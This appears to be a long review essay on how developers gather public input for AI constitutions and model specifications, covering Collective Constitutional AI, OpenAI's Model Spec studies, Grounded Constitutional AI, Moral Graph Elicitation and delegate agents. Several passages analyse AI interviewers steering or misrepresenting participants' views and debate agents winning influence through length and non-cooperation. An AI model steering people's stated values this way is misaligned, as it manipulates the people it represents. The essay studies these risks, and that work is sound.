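Suppose 90% of one group and 40% of the other agree with a statement. Its score is 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36, which is below the cut-off of 0.723, so the statement fails. The paper gives the group sizes as 708 and 386, although these add up to more than 1,002. If the larger group were the one with 90% agreement, the statement would still fail, even though about 72% of all participants would support it. A statement with 85% support in one group and 86% in the other scores 0.73 and passes.

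The cut-off for public statements had no democratic basis. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's Standard constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, so a shorter Standard constitution would have meant fewer public principles. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length so that the training method would work on both, and they acknowledge that no true reference point existed.

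The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 86% support in each of two groups scores 0.74 and passes, but with the same support in each of three groups it would score 0.64 and fail. The method protects only minorities large and united enough to form a cluster. If 20 former prisoners in the group of 386 voted against a statement, they would lower that group's agreement by about five percentage points.

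Participants agreed on most statements, with a median score of 0.70. Huang and colleagues take the low polarisation as a sign of common ground, but some of it probably arose because the statements were general. Participants saw no examples of model behaviour, so two people could vote for an unbiased AI while expecting different answers from it, as people who ask for truthfulness do.

### From votes to a trained model

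Three researchers merged statements that expressed the same idea, because repeating an idea would have given it more influence in training. They then turned each statement into an instruction for comparing two responses, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

This small edit changes the meaning of the sentence. Two responses can both be respectful, and the participant's version gives no reason to prefer either. The instruction always favours the more respectful one, so training keeps pushing the model to be more respectful. If a patient asks whether he can skip a dialysis session, the most respectful answer may be the one that contradicts him least. The researchers also gave every principle equal standing and left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

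About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The Public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and more often described desirable behaviour than behaviour to avoid. The two models performed almost identically on standard tests:

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
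| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from raters' choices | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, from raters' choices | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, which are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale. A gap of 22 points means that raters would pick the Standard model as more harmless about 53% of the time, and Huang and colleagues call the difference only just statistically significant. (Their table labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but their text treats it as harmlessness.)

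The Public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The improvement was comparatively large for disability. On political questions, its answers were two to three points less representative of every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give opinions more often. Although its principles came from a sample of Americans, the model matched Americans' political opinions less closely, which makes sense if people don't want a chatbot to share their politics.

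Because only the constitution differed, the experiment is good evidence that a constitution's text can affect behaviour. It provides little evidence about the value of asking the public, because the same sentence about disability would presumably have had the same effect if Anthropic's staff had written it.

Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. They relied on example responses to prompts they had written to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the scientific consensus, while the Standard model refused to answer. That fits the Public constitution's emphasis on objectivity, but a few chosen examples cannot show how often the model follows its constitution.

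### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI had already written its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and looked for places where the public disagreed with it. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between five and 20 prompts, ranking four responses to each prompt and explaining their ranking. OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might differ, and generated three of the four responses to represent different views of the best answer.

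Participants never read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI gave a reasoning model the Spec and had it rank the same responses. This Model Spec Ranker agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

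The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of responses, a random ranking would agree about half the time. OpenAI had also trained the ranker on human preference data before giving it the Spec. When two responses differ in a way the Spec doesn't address, the ranker and the participants may both favour the one people generally like, and the result counts as agreement with the Spec. Running the ranker without it would help show how much of the agreement comes from the Spec. If the ranker still agreed with participants 75% of the time, the Spec would account for only five of the 80 percentage points.

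OpenAI acknowledges this influence and a related one, that a sentence in the Spec can support several rankings. For example, the Spec said that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Another ranker might read that sentence differently and find different disagreements.

Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model proposed new wording, and the Model Spec Ranker tested whether that wording brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted a change, and a reasoning model judged whether participants' written explanations supported it. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But reading by hand would be impractical for hundreds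 of thousands of rankings.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. It did not ask the participants to review the final proposals, and it admits that its interpretation may not match what they meant. For example, someone who prefers a blunt answer about one conspiracy theory does not necessarily endorse a rule requiring blunt answers about all of them.

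The choice of prompts also limited what people could object to. They could not raise topics that OpenAI had left out, and they judged each prompt separately, without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI gives the example of judging erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence.

### Public input in the current documents

Public input has changed the Model Spec, though its effect on the current version is hard to trace. OpenAI said in 2025 that the changes it had adopted would appear in the next release. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), many changes since the first version came from public feedback. The company collects this feedback through forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input. Dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a group from across the company approves each update.

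In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it did so because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the model within them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the new balance. Neither news report traces the five values to a public consultation.

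Earlier contributions may have survived the reorganisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old. But OpenAI can delete passages whether or not the public likes them, and it removed most of its detailed guidance on style, including sections on curiosity and loving humanity that Mowshowitz would have given more weight.

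It is unclear whether public input shaped the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. Huang and colleagues used the public's principles in an experimental model, which they compared with a model that used Anthropic's own list. Adding the public's principles to the constitution would be harder now that it is no longer a list. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of the Model Spec. A principle chosen by vote has no obvious place in the constitution unless the drafters also adopt an argument for it.

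### Learning principles from people's reasons

Asking the public to write and vote on principles takes effort, and developers already have large collections of human feedback. Inverse Constitutional AI is an attempt to recover principles from this feedback by using a language model to generate ones that could explain people's choices, but many principles can explain the same choice.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes a sentence containing two nonsense words. One response asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, longer response asks what the two words mean. The annotator preferred the longer response and wrote that the request for English seemed dismissive. From the preference alone, a language model might infer that people like detail.

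Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, therefore uses people's written reasons as well as their choices. It combines two sources:

- Contextual principles come from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators compared responses and explained their preferences.
- General principles come from the PRISM participants' instructions to AI models, which they wrote before talking to one.

A language model rewrites each reason or instruction as a principle. Software groups similar principles, and a language model summarises the central ones in each group. The method then scores these summaries and combines the best five from each source into a constitution of ten principles.

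For contextual principles, the score measures how well a principle predicts annotators' choices:

score = correct predictions / (comparisons where the principle is relevant + 9)

The 9 added to the denominator penalises principles that rarely apply. Suppose a principle about suicide risk is relevant to 10 comparisons and predicts nine correctly, while a principle about clear formatting is relevant to 200 and predicts 140 correctly. The first scores 9/19, or 0.47, and the second scores 140/209, or 0.67, even though the first is right 90% of the time and the second only 70%. General principles cannot be scored this way because they have no associated comparisons, so the method ranks them by how closely the statements in a group resemble each other. This is at best a rough proxy for support, since a small group of people can express an unpopular view in nearly the same words.

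Bell and colleagues showed 51 people the method's grounded constitution alongside one from Inverse Constitutional AI. For personal use, 41 preferred the grounded constitution and 10 preferred the other. For governing AI behaviour across the United States, the split was 40 to 10, with one tie. All 70 answers that gave safety, ethics or fairness as a reason favoured the grounded constitution.

When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the preference disappeared. They agreed strongly with principles from both lists, and the clearest difference, on fairness, favoured the inverse method. The researchers conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that few people object to "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" on its own, but they do object to a whole page of such advice that doesn't mention false or harmful information. Votes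 on separate statements, as in Collective Constitutional AI, cannot reveal such an omission.

The comparison does not show whether the written explanations helped. Only the grounded constitution drew on PRISM, and the safety and fairness that people liked could have come from PRISM instead. A test of the explanations alone would compare two constitutions generated from the same annotations, one with the explanations and one without.

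### Values that a model already satisfies

Bell and colleagues have another reason for using general statements. People who give feedback on a model's responses tend to mention how the responses differ. If a model never insults anyone, annotators have little occasion to say that it shouldn't. The researchers counted keywords in the two datasets and found terms related to fairness in 0.7% of HelpSteer2 explanations and 11.5% of PRISM instructions. Terms related to safety appeared in 2.5% and 10.7%, respectively. Directness was more common in HelpSteer2, at 14.2% against 8.3%.

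These counts fit the explanation but don't prove it. The datasets come from different people doing different tasks, and someone describing an ideal model will naturally mention more values than someone explaining a choice between two answers. A stronger test would have the same people do both tasks, for models that do and don't satisfy a particular value.

If the effect is real, it could undo earlier progress. Suppose the hospital's assistant has learned never to reveal one patient's details to another. Coordinators who review its drafts complain about length and unclear tables, but nobody mentions privacy because the assistant already protects it. If the hospital bases its next constitution on those complaints, it may leave out privacy, and the next model could stop protecting it.

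Bell and colleagues also trained a small model on each of the two constitutions and compared the models' responses to 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. The researchers coded the responses themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of those from the grounded model and 37% of those from the other. The models scored about the same on general knowledge and social bias. The researchers call the constitutions their method produces only candidates, because stakeholders have never seen the final principles, and say developers should have people discuss and ratify the principles before use.

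### Chain of Alignment

The heart transplant survey separated people's aims from their predictions by asking about yearly results instead of individual patients. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) separates them by having the public set the aims and experts write the rules for achieving them. Someone without medical training can want a chatbot to keep a user in a health crisis alive and still pick the wrong response.

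One study asked about 300 Americans to propose good outcomes, bad outcomes and values for three kinds of conversation about mental health, from general information to emergencies. GPT-4, a language model, turned the widely supported proposals into draft objectives, and seven mental health experts revised them. About 300 more people then voted on the revised objectives. An objective was kept if more than 75% of voters supported it overall and more than 66% did in every demographic group.

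The second condition resembles group-aware consensus but uses the lowest level of agreement in any group instead of the product across groups. If 90% of one group and 40% of another support an objective, its score is 40% and it fails. If the levels are 85% and 86%, its score is 85% and it passes, and adding a third group at 86% would not change the score. The groups are demographic (age, religion, political party and so on), so the condition can protect a minority that voting patterns would not reveal, but only if the organisers recorded who belongs to it.

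Between 96% and 98% of voters supported the final sets of objectives. A typical objective was that a user in danger "avoids impulsive actions". For each kind of conversation, the experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules, such as not offering unsolicited advice on personal decisions. They judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. If five of seven experts think a rule helps an objective and one thinks it hurts, the pair scores 5/7 − 1/7 = 0.57. A rule's weight is its average score over all objectives.

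A language model scores a response by rating how well it follows each relevant rule, from −1 to 1, and taking a weighted average of the ratings. For example, a response that fully follows a rule with weight 0.6 and fully breaks one with weight 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. A developer could use this score as a reward in training, but Konya and colleagues only tested it as a measurement. On 65 responses, the score correlated at 0.84 with mental health experts' judgements of how well the responses served the objectives.

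That is a strong correlation, but it tests only the step from objectives to responses. The public gave the objectives near-unanimous support, but nobody asked them whether the high-scoring responses were what they had in mind. Konya and colleagues suggest that support was so high because people agree on objectives more easily than on policies. Disagreements may therefore reappear when someone writes the rules. For example, a rule that favours reassurance over clinical accuracy involves a judgement about which matters more, and medical expertise does not settle it. The public also ranked the objectives by importance, but this ranking does not affect the score because the formula gives every objective equal weight.

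The volunteers were also less worried about AI than the wider public. In a national survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 19% of the volunteers. So the volunteers may have been more willing than most Americans to let a chatbot respond to an emergency at all.

### The developer's filter

The four projects gave the public very different amounts of control:

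| Project | What people responded to | Who worded the result | Who decided what stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Each other's statements, after 21 from the researchers | Researchers, with small edits | Participants' votes, with the researchers' cut-off |
| OpenAI's study | Prompts and responses chosen by OpenAI | Researchers and a reasoning model | OpenAI's internal review |
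| Grounded Constitutional AI | Existing prompts and an open question | Language models | A scoring formula |
| Chain of Alignment | A topic chosen by the organisers | GPT-4 and experts | The public for aims, experts for rules |

Some of these choices are easy to check. Huang and colleagues published the participants' votes and their own code, so anyone can try a different cut-off or group the participants differently. A company's internal review is harder to examine because outsiders cannot rerun it.

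OpenAI makes a reasonable case for not adopting participants' judgments automatically. Participants judged single conversations, while some harms appear only across millions of them. A persuasive political message to one user may look harmless, but the same permission could allow mass manipulation. Participants also could not know whether the model would reliably recognise a user's intent.

A second reason for discretion is that separate votes do not produce a usable rulebook. OpenAI wants the Spec to state how to resolve conflicts between rules, for example that politeness does not justify a white lie. Separate votes on honesty and warmth would not have led to that instruction. A thousand people, or a thousand Americans, also have no obvious right to set rules for everyone else who uses a model, and Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that their participants represent even the American public.

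These reasons support a power to refuse proposals, but they do not justify every refusal. OpenAI's reviewers also weighed product changes already under way, and one of the Spec's stated goals is to maintain the company's licence to operate. Unless OpenAI gives a specific reason for each refusal, outsiders cannot tell whether it was protecting the public or its own plans. Consultation then becomes the token participation that critics of participatory design describe.

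The Spec ranks firm rules, which users cannot override, above defaults, which they can. OpenAI also says that it is less likely to adopt proposed changes to higher-ranking rules. The public therefore has the most say over defaults, which individual users can often change for themselves, and the least over limits that apply to everybody. Safety may justify many of those limits, but they are also where public consent matters most.

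Reducing the developer's discretion would not transfer all of it to the public, because the model has to interpret whatever the public writes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models to judges, who must sometimes choose between several readings of a rule that all fit earlier cases. The Public model in Huang and colleagues' experiment interpreted objectivity as a reason to answer a question about the moon landing and to decline many political ones. Participants had voted for objectivity, but not on which questions the model should decline because of it. That interpretation came from the model's training, most of which the developer had designed.

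The easiest safeguard is to show people the result. Konya and colleagues needed only about 300 voters to check whether GPT-4 and the experts had preserved the public's aims. OpenAI could have shown its participants the proposed wording and responses from a model that followed it, and still kept its right to refuse. The hospital could show patients its written rule on waiting time and a dozen rankings that the software had derived from it. Patients who supported the rule might find that the software treats three extra years of life as the "many more years" that justify an exception. To learn how many years they had in mind, and why, the hospital would have to talk to them or have a language model do so, as in Moral Graph Elicitation.

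## Interviews and deliberation run by language models

Surveys can reach thousands of people but reveal little about their reasons, while interviews reveal more but are hard to conduct with so many people. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) traces this trade-off to the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld in 1944. A language model can interview many people at once and ask each of them follow-up questions. According to *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), chatbots get more informative answers to open questions than web forms do, and interviews led by recent models produce responses comparable to those human interviewers get, at much lower cost.

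Some researchers also want the interview to make people reflect. If people construct preferences while answering, questions about their reasons may help them reach a view they endorse, but can also lead them to adopt a view that the questions suggest.

### Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a system that learns a separate reward function for each person by talking to them. In their first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo in Canada taught it what they meant by "respectful". They watched a blue character in a simple game collect apples on a grid that it shared with three grey ones. Each of the four owned a quarter of the grid. The process had five steps:

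1. Software grouped recorded episodes of the game by similarity and picked a typical episode from each group.
2. The participant said whether each episode was respectful, and why.
3. A language model read these answers, guessed which features the participant was relying on, and suggested others to consider. The participant explained which of them mattered. Anyone whose view had changed could go back and revise the earlier answers.
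4. The model judged a new set of episodes and asked the participant about the one it was least sure of.
5. The whole conversation became the input to a language model that labelled further episodes as respectful or disrespectful. A developer could use these labels as a reward.

For step 4, the system measures uncertainty as

uncertainty = 1 − | P(respectful) − P(disrespectful) |

If the model gives one episode probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, its uncertainty is 0.90. For an episode with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, its uncertainty is 0.10, so the system asks about the first episode.

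In the second study, nine people went through the same steps with dilemmas in which a self-driving car must either stay on course or swerve, and each choice harms different people or animals. After the dialogue, every participant in both studies labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers tested how well each method predicted labels it had not learned from.

| Method | What it learned from | Respect | Self-driving car |
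|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 4 or 6 examples, explanations and the reflective exchange | 68% | 65% |
| Same system without reflection | 4 or 6 examples and explanations | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network for each person | 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| One small network for everyone | 30 labels from each person | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect average the success rates on respectful and disrespectful episodes, so guessing would give 50%. Reflection helped in both studies, but the study of car dilemmas had nine participants, so the gain there could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points. Blair and colleagues ran the system on GPT-3.5. Current models are far stronger and might apply the same conversations more accurately.

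The dialogue needs few examples, but on the car dilemmas it took about 18 minutes on average, while participants labelled all 50 scenarios in 12 minutes. At that rate, they could have supplied the network's 30 labels in about seven minutes, and the network predicted their choices better. The dialogue was clearly more useful for respect, where people disagreed more about what counted as respectful.

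Agreement between participants was 0.336 for respect and 0.460 for the car dilemmas, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers found 12 features that people used to judge respect. One participant considered only whether characters stayed in their own quarter, three others used seven features each, and only one pair of participants used exactly the same set. Inconsistent labelling can also lower agreement, and the researchers do not report asking anyone to label a scenario twice. But inconsistency alone would not explain why networks trained on one person's labels beat the shared network, which did no better than chance. At least some of the disagreement therefore came from differences in how participants judged respect.

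Blair and colleagues also report that the model's guesses and suggestions "actively shaped" participants' definitions of respect. Suppose a participant objects only when the blue character enters a neighbour's quarter, and the model suggests also considering whether the character clears away garbage before taking apples. She may realise that she already cared about this, or she may adopt the suggestion because it sounds reasonable.

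The accuracy figures cannot distinguish these possibilities, because participants labelled the scenarios only after the dialogue. If the model had persuaded her to care about garbage, her labels would reflect that, and a reward model given the conversation would predict them well. The nine-point gain for respect could come partly from learning her view and partly from changing it. If participants had also labelled some scenarios before the dialogue, their labels would have shown how far their views moved.

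### Moral Graph Elicitation

While Blair and colleagues keep each person's values separate, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use interviews to build one shared guide for a model's behaviour. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three divisive prompts and discussed how ChatGPT should respond to it. In the prompts, a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and a user asks which weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021.

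The interviewer, a chatbot running on GPT-4, asked participants what they paid attention to when making a choice. It did not count a general opinion as a value, so if they replied with a rule or slogan, it asked about their own experience or somebody they admired. It then wrote a "values card" with a title and a list of things to attend to. The card was supposed to leave out purely practical concerns. For example, when someone chooses a restaurant for meeting an old friend, the opening hours are a practical concern, while the intimacy the place allows may express a value.

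Participants could ask for changes to their card. But before showing a card, the software looked for an earlier one that seemed to express the same value, and if it found a match, it showed that card instead. This reduced the collection to 85 values.

The researchers compared the values using short stories, written by GPT-4, about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three stories each and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that context, such as "when motivation is an issue". The resulting "moral graph" had 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values in it with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. PageRank passes support along the arrows, so if people judge value B wiser than A and C wiser than B, C benefits from both judgements.

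Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process. It also scored higher on questions about legitimacy than two 300-person consultations on Polis, the voting website used for Collective Constitutional AI. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people whose first answers sounded most ideological felt just as well represented as others.

These results show that people liked the process and accepted its outcome, which matters if a developer wants public consent. They are weaker evidence that the cards measured people's values. After the software merged similar cards, 95% of participants felt well represented by theirs. This could be because the cards were accurate, or because they were so agreeable that participants would have accepted many others. Showing some participants a randomly chosen card would help to distinguish these explanations.

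Participants were also about as likely to approve cards from other prompts (38.3%) as cards from their own (38.2%). The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise. But the method is supposed to produce specific guidance, and cards that suit questions about abortion and the Capitol riot equally well may instead be vague. A stronger test would use a participant's card to predict which of several actual replies to the girl that participant would choose.

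A printed interview shows how a card can misrepresent someone who later accepts it. The participant began by saying that abortion was murder. The chatbot asked her several questions about her faith and a time when she had thought she was pregnant, then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that this should apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate hers.

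The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with everybody, although the study was meant to build a shared guide. She refused again. When the chatbot asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, she accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". The transcript doesn't show this restriction being added to the card. Klingefjord and colleagues present this interview as an example of getting past ideology to an underlying value. The interview also replaced her claim about what is right for everyone with a value she had explicitly rejected, respect for each user's religion.

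### Judging one value wiser than another

Klingefjord and colleagues rank values by wisdom instead of popularity for two reasons. A value that suits one situation may not suit another. People also learn over time what matters to them, so an average would discard what the most experienced have learned. Drawing on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, they call one value wiser than another for a person if she no longer needs the second once she has learned to choose by the first. She may no longer need the second because the wiser value clarifies what was important about it or balances it with further concerns.

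People describe their own lives this way. A new transplant coordinator may value following the protocol, and later come to value making sure patients understand it. If she thinks explaining the protocol achieves what she wanted from following it, the definition applies without any claim about an ultimate moral truth.

The study, however, asked participants about fictional people in stories that the researchers had designed to make the change in values look like a gain. In one, someone exhausted by discipline and routine discovers through a love of astronomy that curiosity is a better route to achievement. A story could just as easily show a curious person abandoning one project after another until discipline helps her finish something, and participants might have found that convincing too. The graph contained only one small cycle, which the researchers take as a sign of coherence, but this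 could also happen if GPT-4 consistently wrote stories in favour of the same values.

They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants and that the method is vulnerable to the model's biases. Testing the premise would require stories in both directions and a control group that compared the cards without one. They report that "Informed Autonomy" climbed the ranking as more people took part, and they take this as evidence that expertise rises to the top. It was the most common value among women who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, but only 22% of those conversations produced it. Its rise shows that the value did well under PageRank, but it doesn't show that experience makes people's values wiser.

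Klingefjord and colleagues left training for later work. They suggested that annotators or a language model could rate each response by how well it followed the winning card in its context, and said they were preparing a model based on a larger graph. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents the method as an early example of "thick models of value" and still describes the graph as a way to identify a group's wisest values.

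### Agents that speak for people

In more recent systems, the interviewer also represents the person in a discussion after the interview. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes delegates, which mirror the preferences people express, from trustees, which act in people's interests even if that means departing from those preferences.

In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) ran a public website where agents interviewed users, kept notes on their views and joined debates on their behalf. Users could inspect and correct what their agents had written. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes opened with the same phrase. This suggests that the model's own way of discussing a topic was replacing the information it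 had about its users. However, the comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with.

Google DeepMind's "pluralistic agents" always interview people on the topic first. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities on AI policy topics. For deepfakes, for instance, the priorities were better detection, public education, penalties for posting them and a right to have them removed. Every participant tried three processes, in random order and on different topics:

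- In Direct Discussion, participants spoke for themselves in a group with four AI agents playing other people.
- In Pluralistic Agents, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in such a group.
- In Single AI, one model interviewed the participant, read four interviews with simulated people and wrote the budget alone.

The agent's interview had an opening question about how to divide the money and two follow-ups. The agent then joined the discussion with the full interview transcript. In each of three rounds, every member of the group sent one message, and a separate "Policy Writer" model revised the budget. The agent's instructions made it mainly a delegate, because it could not attribute to people views they had not expressed. But it could change the position it argued for if the discussion disproved the person's reasons, which gave it some of a trustee's discretion.

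Participants rated their satisfaction on a ten-point scale at 7.6 for speaking themselves, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues conclude that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. The 68% figure matches a questionnaire given after each process, in which agents scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 higher. The ten-point ratings imply only about 53%, and ratings collected during the process imply about 40%. For fairness, agents closed 82% of the gap, and the remaining difference from direct discussion was not statistically significant.

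No participants in the experiment deliberated with other humans, so it does not show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. When participants were asked to imagine a discussion with other people, they split evenly between those who preferred that and those who preferred having an agent.

Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one wrote that the agent had been "steamrolled". Differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between being represented by an agent and speaking in person. People may want to speak for themselves even when they trust the agent to get their view right.

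Participants also changed their own preferred budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after being represented. Some of this would probably have happened without discussion, since people often answer differently the second time. No group simply answered twice, and participants did not give a budget between the interview and the debate, so it is unclear how much of the 13.9 points came from the agent's questions, from watching the debate or from ordinary inconsistency. The 1.5-point difference between the two processes is better evidence that taking part directly changes people's minds more than being represented does.

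### Longer messages and more influence

Before involving people, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 deliberations with simulated ones, varying the instructions that each gave its agent. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what the simulated person had wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences across the four priorities)

If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 20 and the similarity is 90.

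Agents gained influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the person's preferred percentages, and when they spoke later in each round. Using logic rather than emotional appeals made no significant difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least.

In a repeat of the experiment with five Gemini models, the final budget was on average 6.2 points closer to a simulated person's wishes if their agent had taken part than if it hadn't. Each ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, so an agent writing 100 words at a time instead of 10 would gain about 3.2 points, roughly half the benefit of being represented. Going from the most cooperative setting to the least added about 3.1 points.

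If the hospital used such agents to discuss its kidney policy, a patient who told her agent to be brief and polite could lose influence to one who told his agent to write at length and concede nothing. The organisers could fix the length of messages and rotate the speaking order, but making the agents equally cooperative would be harder. Some people also have more to say or feel more strongly, and giving their agents the same style as everyone else's would misrepresent them. Eighty per cent of participants were at least moderately concerned that people would manipulate such agents to influence the outcome.

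### Telling reflection from steering

In all three systems, the model chooses what to ask next, which affects what the person thinks about. It also restates the person's view as a card, a guess about features, or an argument to a group. A useful interviewer has to do some of this, so a reader may be unable to tell from a transcript whether the conversation helped the person reflect or steered them.

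*SparkMe* (2026), which evaluates a system for model-led interviews, defines a leading question as one that introduces new content, contains presuppositions or evaluates the answer. Blair and colleagues' system deliberately asks leading questions by this definition, because it suggests features the participant has not mentioned. In a sample interview from Anthis and colleagues, a simulated person calls for strict record-keeping in biological research, and the agent asks how to avoid slowing down urgent medical work. A good human interviewer might ask the same thing, but the question directs attention to one drawback of strict record-keeping. The agent could instead have asked what happens when records are incomplete.

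Checking for leading questions would catch clumsy interviewers but could also remove the prompts that make people think. It would miss steering by omission, as when an interviewer follows up on some of a person's concerns and ignores others. To detect steering, researchers need to compare what people say after different interviews, though this comparison doesn't establish whether any change they find is legitimate.

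### Direct tests of the interviewer

Researchers have begun to compare AI interviewers with human ones, but not on whether they change people's views. Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students to a chat interview with either a person or a small language model. The students described times when they had needed help with their studies. The interviews lasted about equally long, but the model asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65% more text. Answers stayed on topic in both groups and did not differ detectably in how specific they were, although the study was too small to rule out a difference of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. *AInterviewer* (2026) reports a similar comparison and results. Neither study measured changes in views, and an interviewer has less room to change a student's account of asking for help than an opinion about abortion.

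Comparisons between model-led interviews and fixed questions also focus on how much information people give and what kind. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) found that model-led interviews brought out arguments that a long standard survey had missed. Respondents rated the interviewer as impartial, but they might have done so even if it had skilfully steered them. Text and voice interviews produced different styles of answer.

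The interviewer's instructions probably also matter. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites evidence that changing these instructions can greatly alter the questions a model asks. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to different interviewing models or instructions and compared the values they expressed afterwards. Anthis and colleagues compared models, but as speakers in simulated debates rather than as interviewers of real people.

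The most common safeguard is to let participants check summaries of their views, but researchers have barely tested it. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that an AI interviewer's summary may omit relevant details, and separates evidence that participants found the interviews acceptable from untested claims about the interviews' fidelity. Moral Graph Elicitation asked people to approve their cards, whereas the pluralistic agents briefly acknowledged the last answer and then joined the debate without asking anyone to confirm a summary. No researchers seem to have planted an error in a summary to see how many participants would notice it.

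The hospital could run such tests on its own interviewer. Coordinators would choose between the same 20 pairs of patients before the interview, straight after it and a month later. One group would answer fixed questions, while the model would raise waiting time with a second group and years of life gained with a third. The hospital would deliberately include a mistake in some summaries and correct it afterwards. If each interviewed group moved towards the consideration the model had raised, the hospital would know that its results depended on the interviewer. If the groups gave similar answers and still held to them a month later, it would have more reason to treat those answers as the coordinators' own.

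## How models change what people say they want

A model that interviews people influences them for a few minutes. Models can also affect people's answers during surveys, ordinary conversations and months of use. Developers may then train new models on those answers.

Suppose a coordinator who used to put waiting time first now puts parents first. She may only be giving a different answer, because she has seen what the software recommends and doesn't want to look wrong. She may now believe something new, for example that children suffer badly while a parent is on dialysis. Her values may have changed, so families matter more to her. Or her behaviour may have changed, so she argues for parents when the hospital makes real decisions. Most experiments measure answers, and few can show which of the other changes lies behind them.

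### Knowing that an answer will train an AI

People can change their behaviour before a model has shown them anything. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) demonstrated this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects, with neither getting anything after a rejection. In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3 for the responder) than the control group did, but responded similarly to fair offers.

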